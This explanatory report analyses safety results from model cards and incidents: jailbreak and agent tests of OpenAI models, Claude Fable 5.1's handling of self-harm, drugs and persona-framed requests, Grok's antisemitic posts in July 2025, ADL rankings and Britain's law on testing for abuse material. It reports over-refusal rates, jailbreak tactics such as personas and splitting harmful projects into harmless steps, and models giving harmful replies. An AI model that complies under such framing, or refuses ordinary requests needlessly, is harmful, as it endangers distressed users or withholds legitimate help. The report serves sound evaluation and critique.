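OpenAI pointed to gains in some of these categories but also wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with the eating-disorder scores. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637 and the June update scored 0.635. If these are simple pass rates, two scores this close but different require more than 330 graded answers, and on a test of that size Sol's gain of 0.173 would be about five standard errors. Many of the answers may have come from a small number of conversations, which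 would make the result less certain, or OpenAI may have meant only that nothing had become significantly worse.

Even after the gain, GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad answers in about 19% of the difficult conversations about eating disorders. OpenAI ran the teenage tests on GPT-6 Astra with its protections for under-18s already switched on. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in the two where Sol had been weakest. The protections depend on OpenAI working out who is under 18, so the scores don't cover a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult.

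### GPT-6 Astra: hidden intent and harmful actions

OpenAI reported that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on its main tests of harmful requests. It also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. The model has to infer that intent from the conversation as a whole and try to calm the situation.

Astra improved significantly on these tests. OpenAI also ran them with a safeguard that collects warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This could help with someone who starts a new chat for each question, but an old remark can also affect how the model treats a later, harmless request.

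Another group of tests covers agents, which are models that can act as well as write, for example by using a website or sending a message. OpenAI grades both an agent's actions and its final reply, because a model could refuse a request in its reply after it had already done what the user wanted. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests to agents more safely than Sol, including requests for help with fraud or with planning a violent attack.

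### Jailbreaks and the cost of caution

Astra improved most notably at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI had automated attackers write a fixed set of prompts, then measured how often each model withheld unsafe help.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology: severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
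| Violence: moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence: severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had told the attackers to find prompts that worked on its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. In a separate test of biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests, but to 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks.

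To avoid inflating Astra's results, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's methods. But this attacker, too, had been looking for weaknesses in older models. OpenAI's multi-turn test is fairer because the attackers adapt to the model being tested, and Astra improved on its predecessors there as well.

A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. OpenAI suspects that over-refusal explains some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores. It reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6, meaning it is both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones.

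That holds for OpenAI's overall measure but not for every subject. On biology, Astra's safety score for dual-use requests rose from 0.911 to 0.970, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% and GPT-6 Luna 4.2%. The extra refusals may be justified where the worst outcome is a biological weapon, but they affect students and researchers with ordinary questions. In cybersecurity, Astra's safety score on ordinary chats fell from 0.983 to 0.970.

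### A lapse before GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly lost one of these gains. An early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's screening test, though GPT-6 Astra had refused them even with the biological classifiers off. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release.

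## Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026: single requests and long conversations

In August 2026, OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm showed a decline in GPT-5.6 Sol that did not appear in its fixed test conversations. Anthropic's September results for Claude Fable 5.1 show a much wider gap between short and long tests. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, but it properly handled only 60% of whole conversations on the subject.

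Anthropic ran these tests on the finished model without the extra safeguards that separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, so the results apply to both.

### Anthropic's two tests

The single-request test covers 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. The prompts are in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic measures over-refusal with harmless prompts in the same areas and languages.

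In the conversation test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays a user described by Anthropic's policy experts and gradually tries to lead the tested model towards something harmful. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one bad reply. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% on suicide and self-harm and 90% on election integrity, but the marking schemes differ by subject, so the lower score does not show that it handled suicide and self-harm worse.

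Anthropic ran both tests with no system prompt and again with a nearly final version of the one for claude.ai.

### Results for single requests

| Model | Harmless response rate: no system prompt | Harmless response rate: claude.ai | Over-refusal: no system prompt | Over-refusal: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
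| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available there | 0.03% | Not available there |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five models. On claude.ai, its rate was nearly tied with Fable 5's for the highest, and it refused fewer harmless requests than any other model. The system prompt reduced its rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, but also led it to refuse about one harmless request in 300.

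Anthropic attributes most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to illegal substances, and less of it to disordered eating and targeted violence. If all 16 areas count equally, Fable 5.1 must score at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 on illegal substances for that area to account for more than half of the gap.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 also failed more often than Mythos 5 on disordered eating, in 4.31% of answers compared with 2.12%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given the small error bars, though Anthropic describes the two models' performance as comparable. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed in 0.57% of answers.

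### Drugs and harm reduction

When users asked about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give closely related practical detail, apparently to protect the user. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. GPT-4-early, by contrast, had given warnings and then supplied exactly what the user wanted.

Health workers call this kind of advice harm reduction. It aims to lower the risks for people who are going to take drugs anyway, and needle exchanges are one example. Good advice may help someone who is about to inject avoid an infection, while a bare refusal does little for them. But the model cannot reliably tell that person from someone who is still deciding, and practical guidance could make a first attempt seem manageable to someone undecided. A chatbot usually has only what the user types, whereas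 a worker at a needle exchange can ask questions, look at the person's arm and offer treatment.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the user will go ahead regardless. In its card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model leaned towards helping when it judged that the user would, and conceded that the line between reducing harm and enabling it is hard to draw. For claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt tells the model to withhold drug doses, timing, ways of taking a drug and combinations, even if the user presents the request as a safety precaution. The model may still give information that could save a life in an emergency, so a user who describes an overdose in progress should get help.

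Anthropic deliberately marks answers conservatively to reveal a wide variety of possible failures, so many of these answers count as failures even though they discouraged drug use. The 5.33% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how many answers would have hurt someone. Anthropic marked every model in the table this strictly, so strictness alone does not explain why Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. However, many of the extra failures could be borderline answers that a more lenient grader would pass.

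The same pattern has appeared in several models. Anthropic had already discussed it for Opus 4.8, and in the Fable 5 card the company said that teaching models the distinction during training was a priority for future releases. Anthropic then found that Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail about drugs than harm reduction justified. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, it reported that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of responses about illegal substances. Anthropic has so far had more success with system prompt instructions than with training.

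### Why small errors do not explain the 60%

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so some fall in the score is inevitable. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.70% of single requests about suicide and self-harm. If it had the same chance of failing at every turn, and each turn were independent of the others, its chance of getting through a conversation of *n* replies would be 0.993^*n*. For this to equal 60%,

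*n* = ln 0.60 / ln 0.993 ≈ 73

A conversation would need about 73 replies from the model. Most conversations in Anthropic's 2025 audits of Opus 4 had 16. The table compares several conversation lengths.

| Replies in the conversation | Pass rate expected from 0.7% errors | Error rate per reply needed for a 60% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.5% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 93.2% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
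| 73 | 60% | 0.7% |

Unless the test conversations are extremely long, something other than length must account for most of the failures. The prompts may be harder. A single request may show signs of risk, but the simulated user has tactics and can respond to whatever the model says. The marking also differs, and behaving appropriately can be a higher standard than not furthering the harm. A reply that discourages self-harm but handles the user's feelings badly might avoid furthering the harm and still be marked inappropriate.

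The replies are not independent, either, because an early misjudgment can lead to others. OpenAI's safeguards had also weakened in long conversations.

The two scores don't show how much each explanation contributes. Anthropic could learn more by giving the model only the user's last message from a failed conversation and marking the answer by the conversation test's rules. If the model answered well, the earlier exchanges would be the likely cause of the failure. If it still answered badly, the likely cause would be the message itself or the stricter marking.

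### How many conversations the score covers

Anthropic gives the 60% score an error bar of 14 percentage points in each direction. If this is the usual 95% interval, it comes from

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is now the number of conversations. Rearranging the formula gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.14² ≈ 47

The test therefore probably had about 50 conversations, of which the model failed about 20. Scores for other models support this estimate:

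| Model | Conversations handled properly: no system prompt | Conversations handled properly: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% (96% in its own card) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
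| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The percentages for the Fable and Mythos models are all even numbers, which is consistent with 50 conversations per model. Opus 5 has a smaller error bar without a system prompt because Anthropic pooled results with and without "thinking", its name for reasoning before an answer. The same formula gives about 100 conversations for Opus 5, or 50 in each setting. Fable 5.1 always has thinking on.

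There are so few conversations that most of the differences between models are inconclusive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but scored 58% and 54%, a difference of two conversations. Fable 5.1 passed one more conversation than Fable 5, so Anthropic is right to call the new model's overall performance comparable to its predecessor's. Even Sonnet 4.6's 14-point lead over Fable 5.1 is less than two standard errors, so it is inconclusive evidence of a decline.

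The system prompt had a much clearer effect, raising Fable 5.1's score from about 30 of 50 conversations to 47, a change of more than four standard errors.

These calculations treat every conversation as independent, which may make the results look more certain than they are. Anthropic's influence-operations test has ten conversations for each scenario. If the self-harm test works the same way, its 50 conversations come from five scenarios, and a model that mishandles one scenario could fail several similar conversations. The score would also be weak evidence of how the model responds to kinds of users that the experts did not imagine.

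### Judgments that weaken during a conversation

Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts to see what had gone wrong. They rated Fable 5.1 similar to Mythos 5 in most subjects. Even when it engaged with a harmful request more than it should have, it generally still refused to help with the most dangerous practical steps. In one influence-operations test, it helped with a campaign's ordinary messages but refused to plan coordinated posts or invent past activity for accounts meant to look independent.

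Fable 5.1 was less dependable at sticking to a judgment. Sometimes it helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes it relaxed a limit it had already set. In an election test, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Fable 5.1 refused each time, but in refusing it also explained how someone could put such a list together.

Claude Fable 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply when users gave a respectable-sounding reason. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Personas were among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 in 2023. Opus 5 had a related weakness, as its failures in several subjects were concentrated in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role play.

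This result is disappointing because reviewers of Mythos 5 had considered taking the whole conversation into account its clearest strength. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, Mythos 5 refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to. It also rejected attempts to "start fresh" halfway through. Early in conversations, however, it sometimes volunteered technical detail before the user's purpose was clear.

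Anthropic says the problems in Fable 5.1 were not pervasive. But without a system prompt, the model did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. In all three areas, a user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

### Harmful remarks in supportive replies

In the self-harm conversations, reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can relieve or control painful feelings, which implicitly treats it as a way of coping. It also sometimes endorsed a user's fears about seeking help, or made a bad experience with a crisis service sound slightly worse. A test for dangerous instructions would miss these failures, which appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support.

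Anthropic considers such remarks undesirable in any context, though there is a case for them. Some people do feel relief after hurting themselves, and a reply that denies it may convince them that the chatbot does not understand. A therapist might acknowledge the relief as a first step towards finding a better way to cope, but a therapist can see how the patient reacts and return to the remark the next week. A user alone with a chatbot may remember the part that sounded like permission.

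Fable 5.1 also improved in several ways. It asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5, and more often distinguished those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. It did not promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services, which could be false. It was also less likely to suggest replacing self-harm with less damaging sensations. Clinicians disagree about this practice, and Anthropic says research has not shown that it meaningfully reduces self-harm.

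Substitutes had been the most noticeable regression in Fable 5. Its card reported that it suggested them more often than Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and offered a wider range. Fable 5 was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis the user had not mentioned, for example by describing distress as depression. It validated self-harm about as often as Mythos Preview had. Fable 5.1 therefore improved on substitutes but still validated self-harm, as both earlier models had.

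Fable 5.1 made a similar well-intentioned mistake in conversations about eating disorders. When users described restricting their food, it still tended to calculate figures such as their daily calorie needs, usually to persuade them to eat more. Specialists advise against drawing attention to such numbers because a person with an eating disorder may use them as targets. The model volunteered them less often to users who described bingeing or purging. It also regressed slightly by becoming more willing to comment on a user's health from a photograph of their body.

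### What the system prompt can fix

Anthropic responded to the self-harm findings by changing claude.ai's system prompt before launch. The new wording steers Fable 5.1 away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says so first. The prompt already told the model not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort. It also already told the model to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation showed signs of an eating disorder, and to direct users to a working helpline instead of one that has closed.

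A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, and the claude.ai scores suggest that changing the prompt works well for some problems. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt raised the harmless response rate from 99.30% to 100%, while over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.45%. The prompt also greatly improved scores in conversations about child safety.

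The system prompt reduced Fable 5's validation of self-harm less than it reduced the other faults, and Anthropic said it would consider addressing the problem in training. The new instructions for Fable 5.1 again solved it only partly. One bad reply about self-harm can matter a great deal, and the model's 94% score in claude.ai conversations still means about three failures in 50.

The claude.ai scores may also somewhat overstate the model's safety. Anthropic's reviewers studied the model's failures, and the company then wrote a prompt to prevent them. If it measured the improvement on the same conversations, it tested the prompt on the failures it was written to prevent, and the improvement may be smaller with new users. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 favoured the newer model for a similar reason.

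Other companies' apps do not receive claude.ai's system prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections wherever users may be in distress, but each developer decides what to write. A company that builds a fitness coach might give the model pages of instructions about exercise and none about suicide. For an app whose prompt doesn't mention suicide, the 60% score is probably a better guide than the 94% score, but it does not measure how the app would behave, since the app's own prompt could make the model better or worse. Early versions of Opus 4 showed how much damage a bad system prompt could do.

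A model's claude.ai scores can also change after its release. Fable 5's own card reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% on claude.ai, but the Fable 5.1 card reports 99.54% for the same model, which reduces the rate of harmful responses by more than two-thirds. Anthropic says that earlier models' results vary between cards because it routinely updates its tests. A revised system prompt is another possible cause, since the score without a system prompt stayed at 96.94%. In either case, comparing models within one card is safer than combining figures from several.

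Anthropic upgraded the model again on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card also has a section on safeguards and harmlessness. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing that card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable 5.2 as moderately more capable than Fable 5.1. A more capable model is not necessarily better at handling distressed users. Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, but its self-harm score without a system prompt was almost the same.

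## Grok in 2025: hateful content after a change of instructions

The system prompt on claude.ai made Claude safer, but a change of instructions can also make a released chatbot much worse. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Grok replies publicly when X users tag it in a thread, so people who hadn't asked it anything could also read its posts.

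### The sequence of events

xAI changed Grok's published system prompt over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that it now told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, gives the full line, which added that such claims had to be well substantiated.

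Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI made a second change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when it updated the code behind Grok's X account and unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening, but users could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

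The same day, xAI announced that it was removing posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI released a new model, Grok 4. On 12 July, the company apologised and blamed the revived instructions, saying the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It had removed the old code, restructured the system and begun publishing the new system prompt.

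Besides targeting Jewish people, Grok insulted Polish politicians and Turkey's president, and Turkey blocked some of its content, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

### The instructions and the users' posts

The revived lines included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post. xAI said the update made Grok draw on existing X posts, even when they contained extremist views, and so amplify those views. Fitting replies to the conversation would do little harm in a thread about recipes, but in a thread full of antisemitic posts it would produce antisemitic replies.

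Early coverage blamed the line from the holiday weekend, whereas xAI blamed older lines. Both may have contributed. Anyone who checked only the published prompt would probably not have known that the older lines were active, so publishing a prompt is useful only if the published version contains everything the model receives.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, went too far in doubting that a prompt could explain the episode on the grounds that a small change of prompt can't push other models into racism. GPT-4 answered as a misogynist when a system message gave it that character, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 followed harmful system prompts. But those prompts described the bad behaviour fairly directly, while Grok's instructions were to be blunt and pay attention to tone. Willison adds that if such a change was enough, xAI's approach to safety was much looser than its competitors'.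 xAI explained what set off the posts, but not why Grok's training did so little to prevent them.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, suspected that the posts came from an early rollout of Grok 4. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer predicted that a proper repair would require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". xAI's account contradicts her on the cause, but the repairs it announced were mostly filters and prompt changes.

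### How a few lines can outweigh training

Safety training makes some replies more likely than others, given all the text the model has received, including the system prompt and the thread. It does not give the model a set of rules to check before it answers. Developers also train models to follow system prompts, so a short instruction in one can have a large effect on every reply.

In a simplified example, a model chooses between a civil reply and a hateful one. If *a* is the civil reply's advantage, the chance of the hateful reply is 1/(1 + e^*a*). Suppose training gives the civil reply an advantage of 6, and the new instructions and a hostile thread each reduce it by 3.

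| Invented situation | Advantage of the civil reply | Chance of a hateful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, ordinary thread | 6 | 0.25% |
| New instructions, ordinary thread | 3 | 4.7% |
| Usual instructions, hostile thread | 3 | 4.7% |
| New instructions, hostile thread | 0 | 50% |

Real models write a piece of a word at a time, and influences on them do not add up this neatly. But the example shows why a developer could test a new prompt on ordinary questions, see few bad answers, and still have the model post a lot of hateful content on X. The developer would need to test the prompt on hostile threads as well.

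Prerelease tests measure how the model behaves with the instructions it had at the time, so rerunning the tests for hateful content after every prompt change would be an easy precaution.

### What xAI published about Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It does not mention the July posts.

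For its main test, xAI wrote requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes and translated them to make thousands of prompts in six languages. Another model judged whether Grok refused. The "answer rate", the share of prompts that Grok answered when it should have refused, was 0.00 both through the API and on Grok's website, and no higher than 0.01 when testers added jailbreaks. A rate of 0.00 can include some failures, because 14 bad answers to 3,000 prompts would round to 0.00.

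This test would probably have missed what went wrong in July, because most antisemitic remarks are legal in the United States and a user can draw one out of a chatbot without showing any intent to commit a crime. The card has no separate figure for hateful content, and its nearest test is for political bias. xAI asked pairs of questions with the two sides swapped, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model then compared the tone of the answers, so a model that was equally abusive about both sides could score 0, which means no bias. Grok 4 scored 0.36, on a scale where 1 means significant bias.

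The low answer rates also depended heavily on the system prompt, the same part of the system that had failed in July. xAI found that putting its refusal policy in the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, and that warning the model about jailbreaks helped it resist them. The card does not give the answer rate without those instructions.

Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of its cloud service, reports that in Microsoft's tests, Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content than other models the company offered directly, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

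### xAI's later cards

xAI used its refusal test again for later models. The results appear in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Card dated | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 0.07 |
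| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0.00 |

Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests when they came with a jailbreak (0.02 with reasoning and 0.00 without reasoning), perhaps because the jailbreak made the bad intent more obvious. For Grok 4.20, xAI trained the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then rewarded it for handling harmful and harmless requests correctly. This should make its refusals depend less on the prompt, though the published scores do not measure that.

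In 2026 the company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, introduced a broader test with requests whose harmful intent ranges from obvious to well hidden. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 1.1% of them. In August, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported 0.93%. Even if each model had been tested on 5,000 prompts, the difference would be less than one standard error. Between the two models, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test.

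The Grok 4.6 card gives separate scores for child safety, weapons and self-harm, but still none for hateful content. Grok 4.6 was not yet available on X at the time. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published in September, describes an entirely new set of safeguards and calls the model the strongest the company has tested on refusals and jailbreaks, but it also gives no figure for hateful content.

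### What counts as hateful

Policies usually define hateful content as content that attacks or demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexuality. Threats are the clearest case. OpenAI scores threatening hate separately from other hate, and its October 2025 update of GPT-5 did worse on the threatening kind.

Other cases depend on how strict the policy is and how the words are used. A demeaning generalisation insults a whole group without threatening anyone. A historian may quote one to explain it, and a satirist may exaggerate one to mock the people who believe it. Members of a group sometimes reclaim an old insult and use it among themselves with affection or pride.

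One reasonable policy, the protective policy, fails any answer that repeats a demeaning claim or insult about a group without rejecting it. Another reasonable policy, the permissive policy, fails only answers that threaten a group or call for its exclusion. The examples concern an invented people, the Norlanders, whose neighbours used to call them "mudfeet" as an insult.

| Invented sentence | Protective policy | Permissive policy |
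|---|---|---|
| "Norlanders had better stay away from the market if they want to stay healthy." | Fail | Fail |
| "Norlanders are lazy." | Fail | Pass |
| "In 1920 the mayor called Norlanders lazy." | Fail | Pass |
| "Norlanders are so lazy that one ran only two marathons this week." | Depends on whether the grader sees the joke | Pass |
| "We mudfeet are always late," in a Norlander's speech to her family | Fail | Pass |

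A model that wrote all five sentences would score 80% under the permissive policy and at most 20% under the protective one. Neither policy is obviously right, because the protective one penalises a plain historical statement and the permissive one accepts any number of insults as long as they contain no threats. A better policy would have graders judge the purpose of each sentence, but they would then disagree more often.

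### The Anti-Defamation League's comparison

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six companies' models between August and October 2025, after xAI had repaired Grok. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that people and AI graders assessed more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics in three areas: anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism.

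Each model had 4,181 chats, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended questions, conversations with several steps, documents to summarise and images to interpret. Particle's *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
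| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok recognised bias well in survey questions but scored zero in some other parts of the test. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* noted weaknesses in long conversations, images and documents. A model can evidently identify a prejudiced statement when asked directly but fail to challenge the same idea in a document it is summarising.

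With more than 4,000 chats per model, chance is unlikely to explain the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok, though the one-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini means little. But the index measures how well models detect and counter hateful ideas, not how often they write them, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. A model could lose marks for summarising an extremist leaflet accurately but without comment.

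The anti-Zionist category is the most open to dispute. Some people consider opposition to Zionism a form of antisemitism, while others, including some Jews, consider it a political position. The ADL might judge a model that presented both views to be less than ideal, while another grader might judge it to be fair. The overall score combines this category with claims that almost everyone would recognise as prejudiced, so the scores for each category are more informative.

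The researchers also imitated average users rather than people trying to provoke a model, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026). That makes the test more relevant to everyday use than to an episode like the one in July. The ADL cautions that results go out of date quickly, and all six companies have since released newer models.

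Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) reported that Grok produced biased responses and sexually violent language even with "Kids Mode" switched on.

### The argument over strictness

People who favour strict limits emphasise the harm to the groups that hateful content targets. Insults that seem minor on their own can do harm when a chatbot produces thousands of them, and members of the group may see them wherever it replies in public. Because people use Grok to check facts, its answers can also lend a prejudice some authority. People who hold this view think it is too late to intervene only once there is a threat or a crime.

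However, strict rules may suppress legitimate speech. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". Teachers, reporters and moderators need to discuss hateful material, and often to quote it. A company that bans offensive opinions must also decide which opinions are offensive, and its staff may mistake their own politics for neutrality.

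Strict rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless messages, 2,000 of them from members of a minority using reclaimed terms. If it wrongly refuses 20% of those 2,000 and 0.5% of the rest, it refuses 890 messages, an over-refusal rate of 0.89%. A developer would notice the 20% rate only if it measured over-refusal separately for messages with reclaimed terms.

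The free-speech argument is weaker for a chatbot's own remarks than for a person's. If Grok declines to insult a group, the user can still write and post the insult. The argument is much stronger when a user needs help translating a hateful speech, studying propaganda or editing a memoir that contains slurs, because a refusal obstructs the user's own work. It makes sense to apply stricter rules to an account that replies in public than to a private conversation, where the chatbot can ask why the user wants the material.

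## Illegal sexual content: Britain's law on testing models before release

Testers usually break no law by getting a chatbot to produce a hateful remark, advice about illegal drugs, or directions to unlicensed gun sellers like those GPT-4-early gave in 2022. But making or possessing child sexual abuse material is itself a crime, so a developer that tests whether its model will produce such material may commit an offence if the model does. In 2026, Britain passed a law meant to solve this problem.

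### How a test can break the law

The government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal in Britain. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that this ban either prevented companies from testing their models for such material or made testing legally risky. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed, or check that a repair had worked. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they created during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

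A tester can commit the offence without wanting the model to fail. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online, made this point in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). More thorough testing makes an offence more likely. Suppose an image model wrongly complies with one request in 1,000. A developer would need thousands of prompts to measure a rate that low, and a test with 5,000 prompts would produce about five illegal images.

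### What Parliament passed

The government proposed its solution on 12 November 2025, as an amendment to a bill already before Parliament. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), cited a rise in reports of AI-generated abuse material, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report covers a web page, which can contain many items. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but a larger share of them showed the most severe kinds of abuse.

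The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and the two sections on testing came into force on 29 June. The Act allows the Secretary of State to create a defence, only for testers he or she has authorised, through regulations that Parliament must approve. It is not clear whether ministers had made any regulations by early December 2026. Until they do, testers face the same legal risk as before.

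The Act doesn't name any organisations that may test models. The press release mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the Home Office memorandum said ministers could also authorise people in government departments.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and set fees to cover the cost. They may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. Leaks are a serious concern because a successful test produces illegal material and a record of how to get more of it.

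The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in August 2026. The offence has its own defences for the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people investigating crime, but none specifically for AI companies. A company studying one of these tools would probably need the testing defence.

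### Text as well as images

The defence could also cover chatbots that produce only text, although most of the publicity was about images. It applies to tests for "prohibited material", meaning anything that could give rise to one of the offences listed in the Act. These include publishing an obscene article, sending indecent messages over a public network, and possessing a "paedophile manual" (the law's term for an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children).

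The government widened the defence partly for this reason. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the bill's original testing power would now extend to other material, such as advice on grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). A saved chatbot transcript of such advice might count as a manual. Scotland's new version of that offence, which was also not yet in force in August, defines an item as anything that records information of any description.

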